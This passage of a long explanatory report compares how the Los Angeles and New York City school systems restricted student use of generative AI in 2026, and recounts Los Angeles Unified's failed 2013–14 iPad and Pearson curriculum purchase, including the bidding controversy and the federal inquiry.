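The district first said it was reviewing the announcement, LAist reported on 9 November. Four days later, the AI committee met on a date that was not on its published schedule. This was either an extra meeting or a replacement for the one planned for October. Kelly Gonez, the committee's chair, called Google's move a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage" (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?*). Gonez did not think it was a coincidence that the announcement followed restrictions in the country's two largest districts.

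Several members of Schools Beyond Screens also spoke at the Friday meeting. By the following Monday, 16 November, AI Overview had disappeared from Google searches on district devices. The group checked this by collecting videos of laptop screens from parents, and the district then confirmed the change. As in September, staff had acted without a formal announcement and surprised parents.

The timing suggests that the meeting sped up the decision, though staff had already been looking at Google's terms for at least several days. In a statement quoted by ABC News, the district said it had temporarily suspended AI Overview to keep students' experiences "age-appropriate and safe", and that it continually reviews its safeguards, including third-party tools. ABC News and Merod both indicated that the district had used a third-party tool. The district has not explained how the tool works or how long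 the suspension will last.

The district has hidden one feature of Google Search, the AI summary. Students still use the search engine, on laptops that run Google's software, so ABC News overstated the change when it described Los Angeles as the largest district to "sideline" Google. The district's statement did not mention AI Mode. If the blocking tool removes the summary after Google has sent the page, it may stop working whenever Google redesigns its results.

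Los Angeles has not announced what it will do when the new switches arrive. It could turn Search on and continue to hide the summaries, which would disrupt lessons least. But the district would be formally opting in to AI search during its own moratorium and would depend on Google tolerating the workaround. It could instead leave Search off and move students to another search engine, as other districts are considering. Rival engines also produce AI answers, so staff would have to check whether those can be turned off.

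### One essay, two devices

Last year, a tenth-grader writing an essay on the causes of the Dust Bowl could have used an approved AI tool if the teacher had agreed.

On a district Chromebook in December 2026, the student tries ChatGPT and gets a notice that the page is blocked. A Google search for "why did the Dust Bowl happen" brings up links to encyclopedias, museums and history sites, without the summary that would have appeared above them in October. A chatbot may have written one of the linked articles, perhaps without a label. The student reads three of the articles and starts a draft in Google Docs. A design program may still offer to generate a picture of a dust storm for the title page if staff haven't found and turned off that feature. Lightspeed logs the time spent in each app.

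After school, the student repeats the search on a phone, using a personal Google account and mobile data, and gets an AI Overview that lists drought, deep ploughing and falling wheat prices. ChatGPT will turn that list into an outline or write the whole essay in under a minute. The student can email the text to the school account and paste it into the draft on the Chromebook the next morning. The filter doesn't block it, because by then the essay is ordinary text in a permitted program. A teacher might notice a sudden change in style, or check the document's editing history and see that several paragraphs were added at once.

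If the district leaves Google Search off when the new terms take effect, the student will have to start research on the Chromebook somewhere other than Google, though the phone will work as before.

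## How do the limits compare with New York City's?

New York City banned generative AI for younger students only and published conditions for its use in some high-school classes. Mayor Zohran Mamdani and the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, announced the policy on the morning of 2 September 2026, a few hours before Los Angeles staff told their committee about a block already in place. The plan had leaked the night before, when *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026) described a presentation by city education officials.

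### What New York banned

New York City's ban lasts for the 2026-27 school year and runs from 2-K, a preschool programme for two-year-olds, through 8th grade. It affects nearly 600,000 children, or two-thirds of enrolment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). It applies to all software with generative AI that students use themselves, including chatbots and reading programs with a built-in AI tutor.

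New York City Public Schools lists the exceptions to its limits in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, a page for families. The policy exempts assistive technology that students in any grade receive through an Individualized Education Program or a 504 plan. Students with disabilities and those learning English also keep "other necessary tools", a phrase the page does not define. High-school students on career pathways can use the AI tools their courses require if a teacher supervises.

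The school system's page lists e-books, coding software and some assessments as exceptions to its limits on screen time. BetaNYC's *NYC paused AI in its classrooms* (2026), a guide by a civic technology group, instead listed them as exemptions from the AI policy, which makes the exceptions look wider than they are. A 5th-grade class can spend an extra half hour on a coding lesson, but the coding program still can't offer the children generative AI.

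The city banned companion chatbots, which are programs that imitate a friend or partner, in all grades, including high school. The release covers the ban in one sentence, without defining the term or giving a reason, and the page for families does not mention it.

### AI inside existing software

New York also targeted AI features in software its schools already use, which is where the Los Angeles filter is weakest. Mayor Mamdani promised to drop or disable the AI in "more than 38" programs, and later spoke of "more than 30" and "close to 40" (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). Chalkbeat's *What to know about NYC public schools generative AI ban* (2026) reported 38 citywide contracts and noted that officials had not said which ones.

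Ailish Brady, the mayor's senior adviser for education, said schools would keep a product if the company could turn off its AI, and would otherwise stop using it. She said this rule would apply to Amira, a digital reading tutor in 222 schools, and to products from Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, which publishes the most popular of the city's three mandated reading programmes. But the publisher told Chalkbeat that its elementary reading curriculum had no student-facing AI to turn off, and Amira's maker was still asking the city what the policy meant for it. Brady did not directly answer a question about Google's Gemini, though advocates who met with officials said they were told the city would disable it.

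It is also unclear how officials will check that a company has removed the AI. The city's existing software review, known as ERMA, covers only data privacy and security. New York City Public Schools says it intends to add checks for algorithmic bias and instructional effectiveness, which it had originally promised for June. The mayor promised in a release that every tool would get an "exhaustive review," including of its effect on learning, but the city has not yet built a test for that.

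### The high-school pilots

Five AI products are approved for trials in high schools. The mayor's release gave a time limit for each, and the page for families lists expected use.

| Product | What students do with it | Mayor's release | Page for families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quill | Read closely and support claims with evidence | Up to 15 minutes a week | 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Get step-by-step coaching in maths | Up to 20 minutes a week | 20 minutes a week, never as homework |
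| Brisk Teaching | Practise with texts or videos the teacher chooses | 10 to 20 minutes, once or twice a week | 20 to 40 minutes a week, in sessions of 10 to 15 minutes |
| Playlab | Use apps made for an assignment and check AI output for bias | Up to two assignments per marking period | 45 minutes a week, two assignments a term |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Design an AI solution to a local problem | One period a week | One period a week for a semester |

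The figures mostly agree, except for Brisk, where two 15-minute sessions come to 30 minutes a week, not 40. The page also describes its figures as "examples of expected usage", which is softer than the limits in the release. Mamdani gave an overall maximum of 45 minutes a week, and each student can take part in only one pilot.

No more than 50,000 students can join, in at most five classes per school. That is about 5% of all the city's students, according to the release, or roughly 17% of those in high school, by Chalkbeat's calculation. The cap does not cover career programmes, and the city has not published a limit for those, so the number of teenagers using AI in class could exceed 50,000.

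Every high-school student must also complete two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works, its biases and risks, and its effects on careers. Students in the pilots and career programmes take a longer course. A student using Quill would spend about nine hours using it over a 36-week school year. Most students would get an hour and a half of lessons and no practice using AI.

### Teachers and screen time

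Teachers in New York can use approved AI tools to plan lessons, translate materials and draft messages. They can't use AI to grade work, monitor behaviour or decide whether a student moves up a grade or graduates. Qualified staff must write special education plans and provide counselling themselves. Samuels said these rules had not changed since March.

The screen-time guidance that came with the policy is simpler than the Los Angeles version. The city recommends that children up to 2nd grade not use individual devices in class, with no more than half an hour a day from 3rd to 5th grade and no more than 45 minutes in middle school. It sets no limit for high schools.

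Neither city is stricter in every respect. New York keeps 2nd-graders off individual devices, while Los Angeles allows them 20 minutes a day. The daily figure for 4th and 5th grade is the same in both cities. In middle school, New York's figure is 45 minutes a day, or 225 a week, well under the 360 a week that Los Angeles will allow from January. But New York counts only class time, while Los Angeles includes homework. New York's figures for 3rd grade and up are only recommendations.

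### From traffic lights to a ban

New York's policy in the spring was much more permissive. On 24 March, New York City Public Schools (2026) released draft guidance that sorted uses of AI into green, yellow and red. It approved green uses, such as brainstorming lesson plans, and forbade red uses, such as grading and counselling. Yellow uses, such as adapting materials for students with disabilities, needed a trained professional's review. *NYC schools get AI guidance using 'red light, green light' model* (Gould, 2026) also lists research as a yellow use.

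The draft dealt mostly with staff. Chalkbeat's *NYC releases guidelines for AI in schools* reported that officials had not settled whether students could use AI for homework or use their own chatbot accounts. The draft's red list was a real restriction and largely survives today, so BetaNYC's claim that the draft "restricted nothing" is overstated. But parents could learn little from the list about what their children were allowed to do.

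Parents also distrusted how the city had written the guidance. The draft drew on advice from a council that included Google, OpenAI and other companies hoping for city contracts. The school system named a data privacy working group as another partner, but Chalkbeat corrected its story to say the group had advised on earlier privacy policies, not on the wording of the AI guidance.

Opponents had started organising before the draft came out. A petition begun the previous October, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI* (Haimson), asked the city to sign no new contracts for products that use AI and to pause the student-facing ones it already had. It had about 1,500 signatures in March and more than 2,200 by the time protesters delivered it to City Hall. The protesters wanted Mayor Mamdani to overrule the chancellor, and one pointed out that he controls the schools and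 could order a pause (Bamberger, *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani*).

The city changed course in stages:

- **May:** Samuels concedes that "we missed the mark" and suggests tougher limits for the youngest children, in a Chalkbeat report.
- **9 June:** Twenty-nine of the 51 City Council members ask the city to "immediately pause" generative AI in schools (Bamberger, in *Slow down AI rollout in NYC public schools*).
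- **Late June:** Officials postpone the final guidance after about 6,500 comments on the draft, citing a "shifting national conversation", as Amin reported.
- **6 July:** Samuels asks principals to stop buying educational software until the guidance is ready.
- **2 September:** The city announces the ban and lets purchases resume.

When the city froze software purchases in July, it did not have a full record of what its schools used, because principals buy much of their software themselves and the city does not always track it. Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases* (2026) reports that officials at a June council hearing struggled to say how many schools used products with AI, or which products. Officials surveyed schools afterwards but declined to release the results.

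The freeze exempted software for legally required services and for opening schools in September. It still caused trouble because schools often have to reorder long-used programs every year. One Manhattan principal complained that the school had already built its budget and planned extra help for students. When purchases resumed, technology, legal and contracts staff gave requests under $25,000 an additional review.

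### What campaigners still want

The AI Moratorium Coalition, the alliance of parents, teachers and students behind the campaign, had asked for two years in all grades but got one year in most of them. Asked why, Mamdani said a year gave the city time to evaluate the policy, which it could then extend or amend.

The coalition welcomed the ban but wants the city to extend it beyond the first year. It told K-12 Dive that the pilots were "dangerous" and would use students as unpaid testers, with no clear way for families to opt in or out. It also objected to the exceptions and the lack of clear rules on buying AI. Members told Mills Rodrigo that they wanted tighter limits on staff use and better measures for judging the products. Fairplay's *Statement on NYC Public Schools AI Policy* (2026) also listed racial bias and environmental harm as problems the city had not addressed.

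The city has since answered a small part of the objection to the pilots. On its page for families, it promises to notify parents whose children are in a pilot and mentions a "limited evaluation plan", but it describes no way to opt out. The objection is strongest on evaluation, because a trial without published measures of success can't do much to help the city decide what to do next year.

Others think the ban goes too far. Richard Buery, who heads the anti-poverty charity Robin Hood Foundation, objected to a "blanket" ban "without exceptions" through middle school. The ban does have exceptions, and one of Buery's examples, teachers generating lessons for parents to use at home, still appears to be allowed as lesson planning. Another example, faster feedback on students' assignments, supports his objection better. AI that gives feedback directly to a 7th-grader is now banned, and a teacher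 who uses it to mark work would probably break the rule on grading.

### The two policies side by side

| | Los Angeles | New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | All | Full ban from 2-K to 8th; limited use in 9th to 12th |
| Students covered | About 378,000 | Nearly 600,000 under the full ban; just under 300,000 more under the high-school limits |
| Devices | District laptops and tablets, and district profiles on personal computers | Defined by software and classroom use, not by device |
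| Exemptions | None announced for AI | Assistive technology, tools for English learners, career programmes |
| Teachers | Can use AI; the moratorium adds no rules for them | Can plan, translate and draft; can't grade or make decisions about students |
| Pilots | None announced | Five products, up to 50,000 high-school students |
| Who decided | Senior administrators, without telling the board | The mayor and chancellor, after public comment on an earlier draft |
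| Written policy | None published for the AI block | Published on 2 September |
| End date | The school year, or "until further notice" | The school year, unless the city extends it |

Los Angeles has the stronger means of enforcement. Its filter stops students from opening blocked sites, even if their teacher disagrees with the rule. New York is relying on central control of purchases and on schools to follow the guidance, and Mamdani said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to do so. Michael Mulgrew, president of the city's teachers' union, worried that individual schools would have to work out afterwards whether their software complied.

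Neither city's school board appears to have voted on the AI limits. But in New York, the officials who made the decision defended it to reporters, and voters can hold the mayor, who controls the schools, accountable for it at the next election.

### A fourth-grader

Almost nothing changed for fourth-graders in Los Angeles when staff blocked AI, because the earlier rule had already excluded children under 13. The visible change came in mid-November, when AI summaries disappeared from Google searches on district devices.

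The change could be larger in New York. Lincoln Restler, a City Council member, said dozens of parents had complained to him last year about children talking to AI programs to learn to read. A fourth-grader at a school with such a program should now be using it without the AI or reading with something else.

Read literally, New York's rule would forbid Google results pages with AI summaries through 8th grade, because they are software that shows students generative AI. The city's release and its page for families don't mention search summaries. A school that follows the rule strictly would have to hide the summaries or find another search engine.

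### A tenth-grader

Tenth-graders in Los Angeles have no access to generative AI on school laptops for any subject. To learn how chatbots get facts wrong, they can watch a teacher demonstrate it or try a chatbot themselves at home on a phone.

A New York tenth-grader's use of AI depends on their school and classes. A student whose maths class joins the Edia pilot gets 20 minutes a week of coaching in class and can't use it for homework. One on a career pathway might use AI tools throughout a course. But about five in six high-school students are outside the pilots. Unless they take a career course or qualify for another exception, they are in nearly the same position as students in Los Angeles, apart from the two required lessons.

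After school, both students can ask ChatGPT to write their essays. Samuels acknowledged that teachers had been dealing with this for years and promised them support, but the policy gives them no new way to detect it.

### A student who relies on assistive software

New York's policy is clearer than Los Angeles's about students with disabilities. The ban doesn't apply to a program that a student's education plan provides for, and the team responsible for the plan decides what the student needs. For example, a 7th-grader with dyslexia could use a program that uses generative AI to rewrite difficult passages in simpler language, if the student's plan provides for it.

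Brady gave the example of students with severe cerebral palsy, who may type by moving their eyes while a camera follows them, and said they could have as much screen time as they needed. But eye-tracking does not have to involve generative AI, so the example shows only how the exemption works for screen time. For children learning English, Brady pointed to Hello App, which the city created to translate between students, teachers and parents.

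The 7th-grader should end up with the program, or an equivalent, in Los Angeles too. But a New York family can point to a published rule, while a Los Angeles family may first have to find out that the filter has blocked the software and then ask the school to fix it.

In both cities, a student who needs a tool is in a weaker position if that need isn't written into a plan. Brady suggested that New York teachers raise such cases with their school's coordinator for education plans.

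### A teacher

A 9th-grade English teacher in New York can use an approved AI tool to write discussion questions on *Macbeth* and translate a letter to parents into Bengali, but not to grade essays. The free version of a new AI product is off limits until the city has reviewed it, and staff can't accept free software that would normally cost money. The review requirement closes a gap in the March draft, which didn't require free tools to go through the vetting that applied to contracts.

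A teacher in Los Angeles can use AI on a district laptop, and the moratorium itself doesn't cover grading. Other district policies on privacy and responsible use still apply, and the AI committee may recommend clearer rules.

### The ChatGPT blocks of 2022 and 2023

Both districts have restricted student AI use before. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York blocked it on school devices and networks the following month, citing harm to learning. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon blocked it too.

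New York reversed its ban in May 2023, after four months. David Banks, then the chancellor, wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had led the district to overlook what the technology could do. Los Angeles moved more slowly. In August 2023, Superintendent Alberto Carvalho said the district was looking into a more permissive policy, which eventually let students 13 and over use approved tools. The reversals were part of a wider change of mind among district leaders. By that autumn, the head of an association of school technology officers told Education Week (2023) that many of them now understood AI was in almost every product they bought.

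That argument is weaker against New York's present policy, which requires companies to turn the AI off. The earlier blocks also targeted one chatbot and soon looked arbitrary as other companies released their own, whereas the new blocks apply to a whole type of software.

Politics has changed even more. Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition to any rollback, and the campaigns in both cities make that very likely. Officials would also have to loosen the rules under the scrutiny of bodies they created to study them. New York's Technology in Schools Coalition, which includes students, parents, teachers and union representatives, is due to report in April 2027, the same month as the Los Angeles committee's last scheduled meeting.

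Another quiet reversal after four months is therefore unlikely. A gradual reversal in high schools seems more plausible, since New York is already testing AI products there and Kelly Gonez has left the possibility open in Los Angeles. Neither city has shown much interest in bringing AI back into class for younger children.

### Which policy is broader?

Mamdani's office called New York's policy the "nation's broadest" moratorium on generative AI in schools. New York's complete ban does cover the most children, more than 1.5 times the entire enrolment of Los Angeles Unified. But Los Angeles was already blocking AI in more grades, through 12th, when the mayor spoke, although almost nobody outside the district's administration could have known.

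Los Angeles restricts students more broadly, since its limits cover every grade and the district has announced no exceptions or pilots. New York's policy is far more detailed and also covers AI features in approved software and teachers' use of AI. But parents in New York still can't look up which products their child's school may use. The online list of approved tools requires a staff login, so the city tells parents, on its page for families, to ask the principal.

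## What happened when the district bought a device for every student?

Los Angeles Unified set out in 2013 to buy about 650,000 iPads, one for every student, teacher and administrator. It had bought roughly 120,000 when it abandoned the plan. The district reached one device per student only after the pandemic closed its schools in 2020, and it did so mostly with laptops.

### The plan and the first contract

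John Deasy, then the superintendent, announced in autumn 2012 that every student would get a tablet. Most of the district's students came from low-income families, and Deasy called the plan "a civil rights issue" because richer children already had such devices. California was also about to start testing students on computers. The new tests would follow the Common Core, a set of learning goals in maths and English that most states had recently adopted.

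On 18 June 2013 the board voted 6–0 to approve the first contract, which was worth $30 million and covered 47 schools. Choosing a single supplier in effect committed the board to spending hundreds of millions more with Apple, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. Unified awards Apple $30-million contract for iPads*. Two board members raised concerns: Steve Zimmer asked whether another device would suit high-school students better, and Richard Vladovic said the board lacked detailed information on costs. A Microsoft representative warned that relying on one product could prevent the district from benefiting from later price cuts and inventions. Staff replied that the iPad was the better product and that students who changed schools shouldn't have to learn a new system. Deasy and one board member left the room for the vote because they owned Apple stock.

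The district had more than 1,000 schools and planned to provide devices at all of them by the end of 2014. It started with some of the neediest. Federal civil rights officials had identified 29 of the first 47 schools as having unequal teaching resources.

### What it cost

Officials first estimated that the whole project would cost about $1 billion. Apple would get roughly half of that for the tablets, and the rest would pay for training, better internet connections and other needs, the Los Angeles Times (2013) reported. A later estimate of $1.3 billion included Pearson's software and preparing campuses for internet access.

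The district never spent close to either sum. By April 2015 it had paid Apple almost $73.7 million for 120,400 iPads, according to *L.A. Demands Refund for iPad-Based Curricula* (Molnar, 2015). That is about 15% of the half billion it had expected to pay the company. Wireless networks, charging carts and staff cost extra. Less than half of the $50 million budget for the first 47 schools was for tablets.

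Reported prices per device also vary, depending on whether they include taxes, software or a bulk discount. The figures below come from Education Week (2013), K-12 Dive and *LA Unified gets lower price for thousands of iPads* (2014).

| Price | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About $499 | A similar iPad in an Apple store, with no extras |
| $504 | An iPad for the new state tests, without the curriculum, before tax |
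| $678 | The price the board heard in June 2013, with curriculum and extras, after a bulk discount |
| $699 | The same package without the discount, before taxes and fees |
| $744 | The discounted package with taxes and a recycling fee |
| $768 to $770 | The full package with taxes and fees but no discount |

The discount would have started only after the district had spent $400 million, enough for nearly 520,000 iPads. This caused alarm in October 2013, when the Los Angeles Times' *School iPads to cost nearly $100 more each, revised budget shows* reported that leaving the deal early would raise the price of each tablet. But the lost discount accounts for only about $26 of the increase per tablet, and the other $66 was tax and fees that the first figure had left out.

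The district's price, which critics often compared with the retail price, also covered Pearson's curriculum, a case, a three-year warranty, training, technical help and an Apple TV for every 20 students. A board committee later found that buying all this separately would have cost more. But the package was a good deal only for schools that could use everything in it, and $150 to $300 of the price was for a curriculum that schools barely used.

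Most of the 120,400 iPads probably came without Pearson's curriculum. Molnar wrote that all of them had it, but $73.7 million is about $612 per iPad, well below the price of the full package. The district must have bought many of the cheaper iPads meant for testing.

### Paying with construction bonds

Almost all the money came from school construction bonds. Members of the citizens' committee that monitors bond spending objected to buying short-lived devices with long-term debt, but the committee and the district's bond lawyers accepted that it was legal. In April 2015, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the bond market, informally questioned the district about the purchase, according to LA School Report.

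Using bonds also limited how much help teachers got. Bond money can't pay for textbooks or teacher training. The district hired 14 experienced teachers to help the first schools, but because bonds paid their salaries, they could only set up devices and advise a school's leadership team, at most a tenth of its teachers, and could not train the whole staff. *Evaluation of the Common Core Technology Project* (Margolin, Haynes and colleagues, 2014) describes this restriction, which lasted until the district added money from its general budget in June 2014, at the end of the programme's first year.

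Apple and Pearson ran training sessions of two or three days at the start of that year. After that, nearly everyone on the project was busy handing out tablets. Each took about five minutes to set up, or about 2,500 hours for the 30,490 students who received them. One district leader told the evaluators that the planned teacher training suffered so much that "we barely had one".

### A week at Roosevelt High School

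Roosevelt High School was among the first to hand out iPads, in September 2013. Within a week, nearly 300 of its students had got past the security filter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. students breach school iPads' security* (2013). Students found they could delete the profile that the management software relied on to restrict each tablet. Away from the school network, they could then visit any site, and they were soon using Facebook and streaming music. Alfredo Garcia, a senior, explained that students had taken the tablets home and found "they can't do anything with them".

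Students at two other high schools did the same. Herold (2013) reported in *Los Angeles District Responds to iPad Security Breaches* that the district later put the total at about 340 students, while Margolin and colleagues give 185 for the three schools. Even the higher figure is about 1% of the students who received iPads that year.

The district's reaction affected far more students. Deasy stopped all students from taking the tablets home, and staff collected every iPad at the three schools. An update that month prevented users from removing the software, but some schools kept their iPads locked up for the rest of the year. Keeping the tablets on campus also defeated part of the plan's purpose, since Deasy had wanted poor children to have the same technology at home as rich children.

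Few of the tablets disappeared. By August 2014, 96 of the roughly 62,000 the district had bought had been lost or stolen, and 36 of those were later found, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. Unified can't account for $2 million in computers, audit says* (2014). The missing computers in that headline were mostly older ones. Losses were worse in an earlier pilot, where 71 iPads went missing, all but two from one campus.

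### An unfinished curriculum

Pearson, a British education company, was supposed to supply complete digital courses in maths and English for every grade. When the board voted, only a few sample lessons existed. Officials told teachers to treat the first year as a transition and use the samples.

The terms were also poor. The district had bought three years' access to the lessons, and part of the first licence period passed while Pearson was still writing them. One senior administrator wrongly told a public meeting that the district would own the material. Officials couldn't say what the lessons had cost because the district's contract was with Apple, which paid Pearson as a subcontractor. The board committee eventually put the total at $4.5 million to $9 million for the first 30,000 tablets.

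The committee found after a closed presentation that Pearson's courses still had "numerous lessons and even entire units missing across every grade level" in March 2014, eight months after the district signed the contract. Deasy rejected this, pointing out that California had put Pearson's maths course on its approved list and that a company could not submit a partial course. But the state list covers only maths up to 8th grade, not English or high school courses. Staff at nearly all the schools that evaluators visited that May said the promised curriculum had not been available during the year, so the committee's account is more convincing.

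*Hard Lessons Learned in Ambitious L.A. iPad Initiative* (Herold, 2014) quotes Leslie Wilson, who ran a non-profit that advises districts on giving every student a device. Wilson was "appalled" by the Los Angeles purchase and asked "who in their right mind" would spend millions on something they hadn't seen.

### What evaluators saw in 245 classrooms

In November 2013, the board ordered an outside evaluation, and the district hired American Institutes for Research, a non-profit. Margolin and colleagues visited 19 schools between 12 and 29 May 2014, including 15 in the iPad programme and four with other technology projects. The team chose the iPad schools to include all levels and a mixture of heavy and light users. Observers spent 12 to 15 minutes in each of 245 classrooms, mostly in maths and English lessons, and recorded which devices and apps people were using. The team also interviewed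 principals, technical staff and district leaders.

They saw Pearson's curriculum in use once, in a combined 4th- and 5th-grade class that was learning fractions.

News reports said observers saw the curriculum in use in one of 245 classrooms, but 53 of those were in schools outside the programme, so one in 192 is the fairer figure. The visits were short and came in the last month of the school year, after testing, when lessons may not have been typical. Administrators at seven schools said their teachers had used the app at some point. Still, if even 5% of the programme's classrooms had been using the curriculum at any given moment, observers should have seen it nine or ten times, so the low count is unlikely to be just bad luck.

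Teachers and administrators gave other reasons besides the missing lessons. The app was slow to download, and students forgot their login details, which teachers had to sort out before starting. One high school didn't use the app because it had no high-school maths.

The iPads got much more use than the curriculum. Observers saw them in use in 48% of classrooms in the programme's schools, and in 57% of classrooms in its elementary schools. District records for May and early June show that 82% of student iPads had connected to the network at least once in 30 days. The average was 97% in elementary schools and 63% in high schools. Three of the 15 programme schools on the visit list had no iPads in use.

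Teachers often used technology for ordinary tasks. The most common use, in about a quarter of all classrooms, was teaching the whole class, usually by showing a worksheet or a writing prompt on a screen. Teachers mostly did this with document cameras, which are modern overhead projectors, and used iPads in only 11 of the 51 programme classrooms where they taught this way. Students looked things up on the internet in 16% of classrooms and practised maths or reading in 12%. They created or presented a project in 25 of the 245 classrooms, according to Education Week (2014).

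Some teachers had found good uses for the devices. In one school, shy students who never raised a hand began answering questions in a class chat room and then began speaking up in class. Elementary schools liked practice programs that adjusted to each child, such as ST Math, which observers saw in eight classrooms. ST Math's maker had offered a curriculum that competed with Pearson's. EdWeek Market Brief's *Review Examines L.A. Schools' Decision on iPad, Pearson Purchase* reported that KPCC, the public radio station now called LAist, had found that many of the losing products were finished and already in use at dozens of district schools.

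The evaluators did not measure whether students learned more in the first year, so their findings don't settle whether tablets helped or harmed schoolwork. The findings are, however, strong evidence that the Pearson purchase failed.

District officials said they had expected the criticism, and Bernadette Lucas, the project's director, told reporters of her team's "exuberance" at the findings (Romo, 2014, *LAUSD says concerns cited in iPad report were expected*). A year later, the same organisation found that the district was still struggling to get devices to schools and that nobody in the central office was being held accountable for repeated failures (Herold, 2015, *L.A. iPad Program an Ongoing Mess, Evaluators Find*).

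### Why critics thought the bidding was tilted

In March 2013, the district asked for bids that paired a device with a curriculum. Staff narrowed 13 bidders to three finalists, all of which had chosen Pearson for the curriculum. Two offered iPads, one from Apple and one from another seller, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Top L.A. Unified officials worked with Apple/Pearson before iPad deal* (2014). The board could still choose the device supplier, but not the curriculum supplier.

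Mónica Ratliff, a newly elected board member, spent ten months examining the purchase with a committee of parents, employee representatives and officials. The Los Angeles Times obtained the committee's draft report in August 2014 (*LAUSD report faults iPad bidding*). The draft found that the district's requirements seemed to describe the winners' products, though it accused nobody of wrongdoing. For example, the device needed a touch display of at least 10 inches, like the iPad's, and the district had not explained why. The curriculum had to be newly written for the Common Core, and no bidder had finished one. This rule excluded good existing material that a company could have adapted, and it favoured a publisher large enough to promise a full set of courses quickly.

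The district also cut the required warranty from five years to three after it had picked the finalists. Mark Hovatter, the facilities chief who ran the purchase, said nearly all the bidders had roughly doubled their prices to cover the longer warranty. That was a sensible reason to shorten it, but the change might have affected the offers of all 13 bidders, and only three could bid again with the shorter warranty.

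One member of the panel that scored the bids owned Apple stock and had not disclosed it. The committee wanted such holdings banned in future.

Ratliff's committee considered the district's decision to look for a single device reasonable given the deadlines, although it had seen no evidence that a tablet was the best choice for every student. Staff told the board that Apple's bid was both the cheapest and the best, but the price comparison covered only the bids left after the district had eliminated most of the competition on grounds other than price.

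### The emails

The *Los Angeles Times* had asked for officials' correspondence with the companies nearly a year earlier. The district released it in August 2014, first to KPCC, which published its story on 22 August. The emails and other records showed that Deasy and Jaime Aquino, the deputy superintendent in charge of instruction, had been talking to Apple and Pearson long before the bidding. The Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD officials had close ties with Apple, Pearson execs, records show* (2014) described most of these contacts:

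- **August 2011:** Deasy and two aides visit Apple's headquarters. An Apple sales representative calls their participation "historic".
- **December 2011:** Deasy appears in a promotional video for the iPad. Around this time, Deasy and Aquino choose the iPad as the only device for a pilot in 13 schools.
- **22 May 2012:** Marjorie Scardino, Pearson's chief executive, tells Deasy, "I really can't wait to work with you."
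- **24 May 2012:** Aquino discusses how to pay for Pearson's curriculum with Judy Codding, a Pearson executive, and others.
- **2 July 2012:** Deasy reports to Scardino that Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, is "fully committed to being a partner".
- **July 2012:** About 50 district employees attend a conference in Palm Desert, partly at the expense of Pearson's charitable foundation. They get iPads, which remain district property.

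The most damaging email was from Aquino, the deputy superintendent, who told Pearson on 24 May that "we would have to make sure that your bid is the lowest one". Aquino had worked for a Pearson affiliate until July 2011, and district rules barred employees for a year from dealing with a former employer over contracts.

Codding had argued in one message that the district didn't need competitive bidding. The district held a competition anyway, but its curriculum requirements closely resembled what Pearson had suggested privately, according to KPCC. This is more troubling than Scardino's flattery because it suggests that a bidder helped shape the rules.

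### What Deasy and Aquino answered

"I was simply explaining that they have to be the low bidder," Aquino told the Los Angeles Times (2014), adding that he had told other companies the same. The rest of the email partly supports his explanation. In it, Aquino also warned Pearson that the district had no money for training, that the board would probably not support the idea and that buying materials nobody had reviewed might be illegal. An official determined to give Pearson the contract had little reason to raise these obstacles. But "we would have to make sure" is an odd way to explain a rule to an outside company.

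Deasy gave a fuller defence in a memo to the board on 2 September, *Common Core Technology Project* (2014). Deasy argued that superintendents have to meet vendors to learn what is available, and that nobody had broken the district's ban on contact with bidders, which applied only once bidding had begun. According to the memo, Deasy had taken no part in the competition because of 15 Apple shares, worth $7,793.70, in a retirement account. Deasy wrote that Aquino had not sat on the selection panel, and had consulted the district's lawyers before discussing an unpaid trial with Pearson's foundation. Amplify, a rival, had also been offered the chance to test its product, Deasy added, but the product wasn't ready.

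Most of this answers an accusation about the bidding period, and no evidence has emerged that either man interfered then. The critics' main complaint was about conversations in the year and a half before bidding, which Deasy said concerned a pilot, not the later contract. That could explain the talk of prices, since the memo also mentions a larger, paid pilot that the district considered for autumn 2012 and then dropped. But a paid pilot would still have sent money to Aquino's former employer, and the legal advice Deasy described covered an unpaid trial.

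Deasy also relied on earlier reviews by the district's inspector general and the county district attorney, neither of whom had found a legal violation. The district attorney closed the file in March 2014, five months before the emails became public. Officials admitted that the inspector general had not examined the early contacts with the companies (*Calls grow for wider inquiry into bidding on L.A. Unified iPad project*, Los Angeles Times, 2014). The inspector general then opened a second, broader review.

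On this evidence, Apple and Pearson had privileged access to the people planning the purchase, and the purchase then suited their products. It is harder to tell whether anyone intended that result. The record could look much the same if the superintendent was sincerely convinced that the iPad was best and was in a great hurry.

### Cancellation and resignation

On 25 August 2014, three days after KPCC's story, Deasy told the board in a letter that the district would stop buying under the Apple contract and reopen the bidding. He gave a changing market and students' needs as the reasons (Janofsky, 2014, *Deasy puts Apple deal on hold, starts new bidding process*). But other officials later said they would still use the same contract to buy more iPads.

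Deasy resigned under pressure in October. The board said it did not believe he had acted unethically or illegally and expected the inspector general to agree. Aquino had already left at the end of 2013, complaining that the board micromanaged.

Ramon Cortines, the next superintendent, ended purchases under the contract in December and called the goal of an iPad for everyone unaffordable.

### The federal investigation

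FBI agents took 20 boxes of records from the district's headquarters on 1 December 2014. A federal grand jury, which decides whether there is enough evidence to bring charges, had demanded documents in a subpoena served on 21 November. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI seizes LAUSD records related to troubled iPad program* (2014) reported that the subpoena covered Apple, Pearson and the other bidders and named no district employees. A former federal prosecutor told the paper that favouritism could be a crime if it involved federal money or if officials had defrauded taxpayers of honest service, but warned against turning ethical lapses into criminal cases.

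The inquiry ended in February 2017 without charges, and prosecutors did not explain why. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that no evidence had emerged that Deasy or Aquino gained financially from the deal, which is relevant to later claims about payoffs. The decision not to prosecute does not establish that the bidding was fair.

### The settlement

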